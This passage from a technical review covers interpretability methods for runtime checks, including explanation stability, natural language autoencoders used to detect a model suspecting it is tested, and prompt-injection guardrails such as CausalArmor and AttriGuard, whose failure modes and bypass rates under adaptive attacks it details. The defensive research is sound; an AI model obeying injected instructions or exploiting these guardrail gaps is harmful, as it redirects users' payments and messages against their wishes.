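| Gradient with attested local stability | | Differentiable functions whose gradient is limited in size |

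The condition in the first row amounts to low curvature. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a straight-line prediction from x₀ is wrong by at most βd²/2 at distance d. With β = 2, the error is at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, but at a distance of 1 the bound is 1, which is useless for a model that outputs probabilities. Limiting only the size of the gradient is not enough, because the gradient could still change abruptly right next to x₀.

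In the last row, the explanation comes with a radius r, a number δ and a guarantee that, for any two inputs within r of x₀, the two explanations differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. For gradients, this is the low-curvature condition again, but only around one input, so the model can be arbitrarily complicated elsewhere. The guarantee still has to be established, which is the aim of stability certificates.

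The positive results count any reduction in complexity as informative, however small, so SHAP explanations of shallow trees may not be *useful*. The negative results concern what an explanation implies for other inputs. If the answer's log-probability drops by 4.0 when the Sunday sentence is removed, that is still a fact about the model on that input, but under these theorems it implies little about the next question.

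### Rankings that flip when the model is retrained

Deployed models also change, because organisations retrain them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that retraining can defeat any ranking of correlated features. They consider the overall importance of each feature in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties of a ranking:

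- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender's data include income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Training with different random seeds produces two equally accurate models, one that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, and so is not faithful to that model. The proof checker Lean has verified this theorem.

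Two independently trained models disagree half the time about which of two interchangeable features ranks higher. The disagreement rate on a standard breast cancer dataset was 48%. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. It is harder to predict how strongly one feature dominates the other. For gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, the theory predicts a ratio of about 5.3 when the correlation is 0.9, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

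Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over an ensemble of separately trained models, so that interchangeable features tie. With 25 or more models, the flip rate fell below 1%. This is a sensible way to describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but it is less helpful for a runtime rule, because the system runs only one of those models, and that one may rely almost entirely on income. A rule that sends an application to a caseworker whenever the debt ratio is the top feature could behave differently after a routine retraining on the same data. Adding the two features' attributions and comparing the sum with a threshold would probably avoid most of the problem.

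### Explanations in words

A natural language autoencoder produces an explanation that looks much more like a direct answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models at Anthropic to work as a pair. The verbalizer receives an activation h, the list of numbers inside a language model at one token, and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training minimizes the average squared error

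‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. A reconstruction that explains none of the variance is no better than always guessing the average activation, and one that explains all of it is perfect. Anthropic's autoencoders explained 60% to 80%.

This objective does not require the text to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that reconstruction quality is used to test the faithfulness of these explanations, and instead judges each claim separately. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, "the yellow house by the river" can lead a visitor to the right house even if the house is white, as long as it is the only one by the river.

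*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures this gap. Given an explanation and 40 activations, a program picked the right activation 95.0% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. After the researchers replaced one claim in the explanation with a fluent falsehood, the program still picked the right activation 94.9% of the time. The falsehood increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, whereas using a different activation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

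Verbalizers begin by learning from another model's guesses about what an activation contains. In a further experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the researchers asked for deliberately false guesses. After full training, the resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible given the text Qwen had read. About 92% of the normal autoencoder's statements were also implausible, so it was a weak baseline. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs.

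Anthropic's autoencoders for larger models are more accurate, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found false claims at a substantial rate. The errors are often close to the truth. For a text about a Korean dynasty, the explanation might name a king the text does not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

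Further training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that with the standard method, explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. When the reward was based on how well the text distinguished whole distributions of activations, instead of how well it recovered a single one, the gain in usefulness remained and unsupported details increased more slowly.

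Explanations can therefore be useful even when many of their sentences are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. They treat the rate as a relative measure, since a rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. Speed is also an obstacle to using the method at runtime, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of text.

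### Is a measured association enough?

A designer could reply that none of this matters for a rule that only predicts errors, because such a rule is judged by its recall and false positive rate, and both can be estimated from labelled cases. The museum rule's recall of 0.60, measured on 100 wrong answers, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. That calculation is valid whether the drops reflect the model's computation or come from an arbitrary formula.

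The reply is correct as long as the model, the data and the settings of the explanation method stay the same. The impossibility theorems do not contradict it, because they concern what can be inferred from an explanation when the model could be any function in a large class. A deployed system runs one particular model, and labelled cases provide information about that model's errors, so the explanation does not have to. For example, the gains from Ye and Durrett's calibrator would be just as real if LIME's attributions were unfaithful.

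The old labels no longer guarantee anything under new conditions. An association may depend on the mix of cases, as the reversal between two hospitals suggested, or on which of two correlated features the current model uses. Retraining can change which feature the model uses even when the data and the model's accuracy stay the same.

A faithful explanation would solve only part of this problem. Suppose the museum rule is applied to questions about the opening hours of famous museums, which the model can answer correctly without the context. The drops still correctly measure how much each answer depends on the context, but a small drop is no longer a sign of a wrong answer, so the rule withholds many good ones. A faithful score keeps its meaning when the questions change, but it may not predict errors as well. A designer who knows what the score measures can still foresee the problem with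 famous museums. If the score merely happened to work, the designer would first learn of the problem from a rise in mistakes. In either case, the designer needs new labelled cases to find out how well the rule works.

The reply also fails for repairs, which depend on the effect of a change rather than on a correlation with errors. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with measured effects in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained classifiers to identify the sentiment of film reviews from sparse autoencoder features, then ranked the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. For a small neural classifier, the correlations between the three methods' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, which might seem to confirm the rankings.

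The researchers then changed each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its output towards "wonderful" or "awful". The attributions had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the shift. Their correlations with its direction were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Some disagreement was to be expected because the attributions explained the classifier, while the interventions changed GPT-2's own output. But a repair system that relied on a separate detector would have the same mismatch. The attributions would indicate roughly which features to change, but not whether to turn them up or down.

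Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the features that had changed with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the AUROC was 0.520, barely above chance. Attributions may therefore be a poor guide to fixing an output that is wrong because something is missing.

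Direct intervention gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an explanation that described Claude as planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to say "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. This is good evidence that the plan in the explanation influenced the poem, but a system that made automatic repairs with that success rate would have to check every result before releasing it.

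## Does influence on an action show whether the action was allowed?

An explanation can be faithful to what an output depended on, and a decision based on it can still be wrong if the decision should depend on something else. This happens with AI agents, which are language models that can call tools to do things like read email or transfer money. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if the user had written them. Some guardrails try to stop this by checking, before a tool call runs, whether the user's request or some outside text is driving the call, but they need to determine whether the user allowed it.

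### Comparing the request with outside text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply leave-one-out ablation to tool calls. Their guardrail checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. Let C be the agent's whole context and Y the call it proposes. The influence of a part X of the context is

Δ(X) = [ log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X) ] / |Y|

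where |Y| is the number of tokens in Y, so that long outputs do not get larger scores. The guardrail computes this for the user's request U and for each tool result S, and flags every tool result for which

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

With the margin τ at 0, the guardrail flags a tool result that influences the call more than the request does. Raising τ makes it flag more results. A second language model then removes any instructions from the flagged results, the guardrail deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading them, and the agent chooses again.

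Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities this requires, so a smaller open model computes them. The influence scores therefore describe the smaller model, not the agent. Kim and colleagues justify the substitution by reporting that substitutes with more than 12 billion parameters caught nearly all attacks.

CausalArmor was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table gives the results for the benchmark's standard attack.

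| Agent | Successful attacks: without → with CausalArmor | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% |

Tasks without an attack took 22% to 30% longer with the guardrail. On DoomArena, where the attacker can read the conversation and adapt to it, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without the guardrail and 3.7% with it. This is strong protection, but the two stronger agents completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, where few of the standard attacks had succeeded even without the guardrail.

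### Running the agent a second time

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test whether the agent would still make the call if outside text supplied facts but had less power to direct it. For each step, their guardrail does the following:

1. The agent proposes a call after reading the original tool results.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results, keeping the facts but weakening anything that could steer the agent.
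3. The agent chooses again in a "shadow run", with the same earlier actions but the rewritten results.
4. The guardrail compares the two. If the shadow run does not use the same function, it blocks the call. If the shadow run contains an identical call, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

The call that finally runs is the one based on the original results, so a detail lost in rewriting cannot corrupt it.

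In the main AgentDojo comparison, AttriGuard stopped every attack of four standard types. Without it, the attacks succeeded on average 16.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, task completion without an attack rose from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.3% for Llama, while the average time per task roughly tripled. Attacks optimized against AttriGuard succeeded in 6.6% and 9.8% of cases, respectively. In all the successful cases, the attacker's aim was to make the agent visit a certain website, which could pass as research for the user's task. The agent would do this without much steering, so the call still appeared in the shadow run.

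*SPANGUARD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) retested CausalArmor and AttriGuard with smaller guard models of about 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time without a defence, 3.3% with CausalArmor and 2.9% with AttriGuard. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 25.1%, 2.7% and 8.1%. Both guardrails therefore work outside their developers' own tests, though less well.

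### A transfer to Alice

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives an example in which a tool's output influences an action but does not authorize it. A user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but does not include her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer, because the agent cannot make it otherwise. But the user chose Alice as the recipient, and the tool only supplied her account number.

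The table works through the example with invented influence scores, chosen to resemble the average changes that Ahad and colleagues measured.

| Case | Influence of request | Influence of tool result | Difference | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies Alice's account number | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 | Yes |
| The tool supplies the same number | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | Yes |
| The tool result redirects the money to Mallory | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 | No |

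With τ = 0, CausalArmor would flag the second and third cases, even though the first two calls are identical and the user authorized both. None of the scores is wrong, since the account number did come from the tool in the second case.

CausalArmor responds to a flag by rewriting rather than refusing. The rewriting model should leave Alice's account number in place, so the flag usually only delays the task. In a reconstruction of CausalArmor, Ahad and colleagues found that 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the rewriting step, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. They did not show that any of these tasks failed as a result.

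Ordinary work often involves looking up a missing detail. Among 29 privileged decisions in harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, and in 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 16 to 94 percentage points.

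### The same action with the value from another source

Those tasks also differed in other ways, so Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In each case, they moved one value the action needed from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The value, the action, its intended effect and the user's permission stayed the same. They then used Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B to score the action, subtracting the influence of the outside text from the influence of the request. A lower score makes the action look more like an attack.

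| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that moved toward the attack region | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in score | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Change in the request's influence | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Change in the tool result's influence | +0.75 | +0.48 |

Nearly all of the movement (99.7% for Llama and 96.4% for Gemma) came from the value whose source had changed, so the method was measuring influence correctly. With the threshold at zero, the change of source changed the verdict in 20 cases for Llama and 18 for Gemma, always from allowing the action to flagging it.

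The researchers also scored unauthorized versions of the actions, such as a transfer to Mallory. These scored as more attack-like than the authorized actions with a tool-supplied value, by an average of 0.53 for Llama and 0.46 for Gemma, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The score therefore responds to real violations, but the harmless change of source changed it more on average, by 0.65 for Llama and 0.50 for Gemma.

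The result is less consistent across individual cases. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases for Llama but only 14 of 24 for Gemma. The researchers supplied the unauthorized actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. Because CausalArmor's code was unavailable, they rebuilt its score from the published description. The results apply to this rebuilt score and may not exactly match what the original implementation would produce.

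### Choosing a threshold

A guardrail acts on the level of the score, so a larger change in the score would do no harm if some threshold still separated authorized from unauthorized actions. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold on 48 authorized and 48 unauthorized actions derived from the 24 cases.

| Scorer and threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
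|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no harmless flags | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma, zero | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma, no harmless flags | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

A threshold that avoids all false alarms misses 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. The researchers constructed these cases to isolate the effect of a value's source, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary use. But they show that tuning the threshold cannot supply the missing information about whether an action was allowed.

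AgentWatcher uses a language model to apply written rules to the most influential text, but this more elaborate reading of the same evidence did not solve the problem either. When outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 actions in each group. Stopping whenever such an instruction appears may be reasonable, but the verdict then reflects the surrounding text and no longer distinguishes permitted actions from forbidden ones. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0% and completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

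### Which calls reach the review

AttriGuard's verdict depends on the route a call takes rather than on a single score. A call with an identical counterpart in the shadow run goes ahead without further review. Ahad and colleagues ran the guardrail 240 times on authorized calls and 240 times on matched unauthorized ones.

| | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
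| Reached the review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the review | 112 (66% of those reviewed) | 86 (85% of those reviewed) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The review blocked a larger share of the unauthorized calls it received, but far fewer of them reached it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorized calls 10.8 percentage points less often than authorized ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often, so the true difference could be in either direction. The interval is wide because the runs repeated only 24 cases. Someone who tested only the review would conclude that AttriGuard separates the two kinds of call much better than it did in these runs.

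An automatic pass means the agent proposed the same call in both runs. If outside text still steers the agent after the rewriting, the agent can propose the same unauthorized call both times. The conflicting instruction may have had this effect here, but Ahad and colleagues did not establish that it did.

### What happens after a block

Those runs ended at the guardrail's verdict, so the researchers also ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks, five times per condition, to see what agents did next. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. The confidence interval for this reduction, 4 to 43 percentage points, excludes zero, so AttriGuard did provide protection even though it separated the matched calls poorly.

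AttriGuard's effect on authorized outcomes was less certain. When outside text conflicted with the user, the authorized outcome occurred in 38 runs without AttriGuard and 47 with it, but the interval for this difference includes zero. When outside text agreed with the user, the authorized outcome occurred in 60 runs without AttriGuard and 52 with it. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorized outcomes more under conflict than under agreement, but they found the opposite.

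Under conflict, AttriGuard blocked 13 calls that would have caused the unauthorized outcome, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also wrongly blocked nine calls that would have carried out the user's request, and the agent did not complete the request in any of those runs.

The researchers also found a fault in the version they tested. After some interventions, the program skipped its usual check on the next calls, and 18 of 168 privileged calls ran unchecked. Fifteen of these had an authorized effect and two produced the unauthorized outcome. Only two defended runs ended in that outcome, so the unchecked calls probably account for both. A small patch restored the check.

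### Checking permission separately

A permission rule for the transfer could require the recipient to be someone the user named and the account to belong to that person. It could also allow the account number to come from the bank's records. Such a rule accepts both transfers to Alice and rejects the one to Mallory, however much the tool result influenced each call.

Permission can differ between parts of a single tool call. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses the choice of tool and each argument separately. An outdated email address, for example, has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it competes with the correct address when the model chooses a recipient. The paper found that models partly take permission into account. A statement that competed with the correct choice lowered that choice's score by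 2.08 when a label marked its source as trusted, and by 1.10 when the label marked it as untrusted, although the untrusted statement should have had no effect.

A hidden influence can become visible when better evidence is removed. In one task, the user authorized two bags on a flight, but an old stored preference was for four. The model chose two. When the researchers removed the authorization, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. Even people find permission hard to judge. Three outside annotators working from written rules agreed on the exact label for a piece of evidence only 67% of the time.

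Asking directly about permission can still help considerably. Wang and colleagues' proposed guardrail, SpanGuard, divides tool results into short passages and has a small language model judge whether each passage gives the agent an instruction and whether the user authorized that instruction. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time when the model answered these two questions separately, compared with 18.3% when it judged in a single step whether a passage was an injection.

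Sometimes a user's request leaves the decision to outside text. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The account number has to come from the file whether the bill is genuine or an attacker has altered it, so the number's source can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Their guardrail passes such actions to a language model, which compares them with the request and looks for signs of manipulation. The guardrail allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and stopped 96.8% of attacks, but did worse for agents that work with software projects or online shops, where legitimate values often come from untrusted text.

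Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing forged bill may still get through. The AttriGuard paper puts such cases out of scope and removes 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, including those in which the user hands the decision to outside text. If the user has authorized payment of whatever bill the file contains, the payment matches the request, so the guardrail would have to check whether the bill is genuine.

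## Can a signal that detects errors also correct them?

Correcting an output would be more useful than blocking a tool call or withholding an answer, which leaves the task undone. Several studies from 2026 tried to correct errors using the same internal signal that a probe uses to detect them, testing this on hundreds or thousands of outputs. Most found that a signal can detect errors well and still be nearly useless for correcting them. Zhao and colleagues did correct errors this way for two arithmetic expressions, each time by changing a single feature.

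### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight and adds up the results, w · h. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe reads how far h lies along it without changing the output. Activation steering changes h itself. While the model is running, software replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. The later layers then work with h′. If right answers have high values of w · h, the obvious idea is to set v = w and push wrong answers towards the right ones.

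One statistical problem with this is that the best probe for detecting errors can give weight to parts of h that have no connection with whether the answer is right. In an invented example, h consists of two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The first is higher by 1 on average when the answer is right, and the second has the same average either way. A probe that reads only the first number has an AUROC of 0.76. The best probe subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first and reaches 0.95, because the subtraction removes noise that the two numbers share. Steering with those weights would push the second number down as well as pushing the first up.

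The difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, here (1, 0), avoids that side effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the classes' average activations, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for noise, as the best probe does, and a very large λ gives Δμ. The researchers tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the model equally on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probing directions had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but they shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ.

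Even Δμ shows only how right and wrong answers differ, which may have little to do with what made them right or wrong. If a model is often wrong about small museums, an activation that represents "small museum" will predict errors, but reducing that activation does not give the model the museum's opening time.

### Detection without correction

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to steer seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) away from hallucinations. Each model answered 500 trivia questions. The researchers computed the difference in average activations between hallucinated and correct answers, and added it at one layer just before the model began its answer. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

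This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The best probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models, output confidence detected errors better. The smallest model answered 13% of the questions correctly, and a push cannot supply facts that a model never learned. It is also surprising that the push corrected no wrong answers at all, since random pushes have corrected a few in other experiments. This edit may therefore have barely affected the outputs. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the direction merely correlates with errors or they pushed in the wrong place or by the wrong amount.

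*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognize which of 400 patient cases needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B recognized 65 of the 144 urgent cases in its written replies. Its activations carried a much stronger signal, and a probe on them separated urgent from non-urgent cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried several ways of making models act on such information.

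| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognized hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features in a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

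The first two rows are for Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts. Switching off hazard concepts unexpectedly corrected some missed hazards, but switching off random concepts corrected more, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The steering direction for Qwen was the average difference between hazards it had recognized and those it had missed. At strength 10, steering corrected 15 more hazards than it lost. The researchers ran no random control at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction lost more hazards than it corrected, so the improvement is probably real.

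The table covers only hazards, though. It leaves out 256 harmless cases, where pushing a model towards raising the alarm could cause false alarms. The paper's headline gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen "knows" and what it does is also too large. The paper subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, which are different quantities, and the detection rate was 73%, not 45%, when measured with a better program for reading Qwen's replies.

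*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines errors that the model should have been able to avoid, on medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got wrong in others. Liu tried 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering did change 38% to 56% of the answers in the conditions where Liu examined the full text.

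Liu's explanation is that the direction associated with these errors overlaps with the computation that answers the question. Removing that direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Pushing the activations along the component shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. A small neural network trained to edit the activations did better than any fixed direction, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct ones wrong, which suggests that the overlap is only partial.

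Using a larger or better-trained model did not make steering reliable in *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which tested six sizes of the Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. After only 1,000 training steps, probes could read the target information with AUROCs of at least 0.99 at every size. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, made it worse in four, and made it better in one.

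About two of 48 results would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the one success means little. The four harmful results are harder to explain by chance because they all came within the first 2,000 steps. The tests that found no detectable effect could have missed small ones, especially in the two largest models, where measurement noise exceeded the largest effect found anywhere. Still, a probe with near-perfect accuracy did not provide a useful way to control these models.

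### Where steering works

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also followed Pythia through training, but found that the benefit of steering was negligible at first and grew at two model sizes. Their probe decoded which answer was correct, which is much more helpful than detecting only that something is wrong.

*Legible Failures* (2026) describes how such a repair works. The model reads six associations and later has to recall one of them. A probe estimates from the activations which of the six is the right one, ĉ, and the system compares it with the model's answer, e. It then adds a push in the direction

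μ_ĉ − μ_e

where each μ is the average activation for that answer. If the probe agrees with the model, the difference is zero and nothing changes. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, although the push turned some right answers wrong when the probe had misread them.

Steering can also work well when the model only has to choose between two things it already does. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one is addressed to the intended recipient. Changing the activation along one direction made the agent act instead of asking in 72% to 100% of these cases across five model families. Changing it along random directions affected at most one case in any family.

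A second probe read whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. It was also highly accurate, but changing the activation along its direction had almost no effect in the two families where the researchers tried it. In most families, the model represented the request as clear and asked anyway. Probes can therefore read two directions equally well when only one controls the behaviour, and their accuracy does not show which one it is.

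The second probe was still useful for deciding when to steer. The system intervened only if the request looked clear and the model was about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 episodes with Qwen2.5-3B, this cut failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the agent asked only two to four fewer legitimate questions. A prompt telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made things worse in all three runs. The setting was very simple, with three items per workspace, and only five of the thirteen model families considered were suitable for the study.

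Making a model say "I don't know" is a similar change of behaviour. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among errors the models were unsure about, but by only 2 to 5 points among confident errors. They also looked at wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five other attempts. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of these, while steering in random directions corrected 6% to 9%, so the method hardly made the models more accurate, though it could make them more cautious.

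### Counting repairs and damage

Even a repair that often works can do more harm than good if the system applies it to answers that were already right. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to intervene only when a probe predicts an error. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 school-level maths problems. Their probe used the activations at the end of the reasoning, before the model gave its answer, to predict whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The system then either inserted text that prompted the model to continue or steered it away from finishing. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

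| Intervention | On every problem | Only on flagged problems |
|---|---|---|
| Start another step | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| "Let me double-check this step by step" | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| "Wait, let me double check" | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully" | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Steering in the last layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Steering in the middle layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

Restricting the intervention to flagged problems was better in every row, mainly because it left most of the right answers alone. But the gains were small, and two of the six interventions still lowered accuracy.

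The net gain in correct answers is

net gain = E·r − C·d

where E is the number of errors flagged, r the share of them that the intervention repairs, C the number of correct answers flagged, and d the share of those that it damages. In the first row, the probe flagged 12.3% of the problems, or about 162. Of these, 90 had wrong answers, so about 72 had right ones. Starting another step fixed 26 of the wrong answers and broke 14 of the right ones:

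90 × 0.29 − 72 × 0.19 ≈ 26 − 14 = 12

The intervention fixed 26 answers and broke 14, a net gain of 12 out of 1,319, or the 0.91 points in the table. The gain may be partly luck, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the intervention were equally likely to fix or break an answer, and this was the best of six interventions.

The formula also shows how precise the flags must be. If p is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, the intervention helps only if

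p > d / (r + d)

At these rates, the intervention helps only if p exceeds 0.40, and here p was about 0.56. If the model made half as many errors, and the probe and the repair worked as before, the probe would flag about 45 errors and at least 72 correct answers. The intervention would then fix 13 answers and break at least 14, a slight net loss. Precision would also fall if the probe became less accurate, and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, its AUROC was only 0.64.

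*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for the whole population of outputs. If a share e of them is wrong, the error rate falls by

e · recall · r − (1 − e) · false positive rate · d

For a system that makes almost no errors, the first term is close to zero and correction can only do harm. The paper gives this as the reason its corrections slightly worsened the strongest models' answers to questions about physical constants.

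In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), one probe-triggered intervention fully repaired 12.58% of erroneous medical answers and made 1.84% of safe ones worse. If each worsened safe answer counts as a new error, the intervention reduces the total number of errors only when more than about 13% of the original answers are wrong.

### Three responses to an alarm

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, kept the detection signal the same and varied the response to it. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes detected the altered context with AUROCs above 0.98, but did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

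When the probe raised an alarm, the system either told the model to recheck, had it regenerate the previous step, or sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one the probe scored as least like an error. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems.

| Response | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a recheck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 | +5 |
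| Sample several versions and choose | 4 | 1 | +3 |

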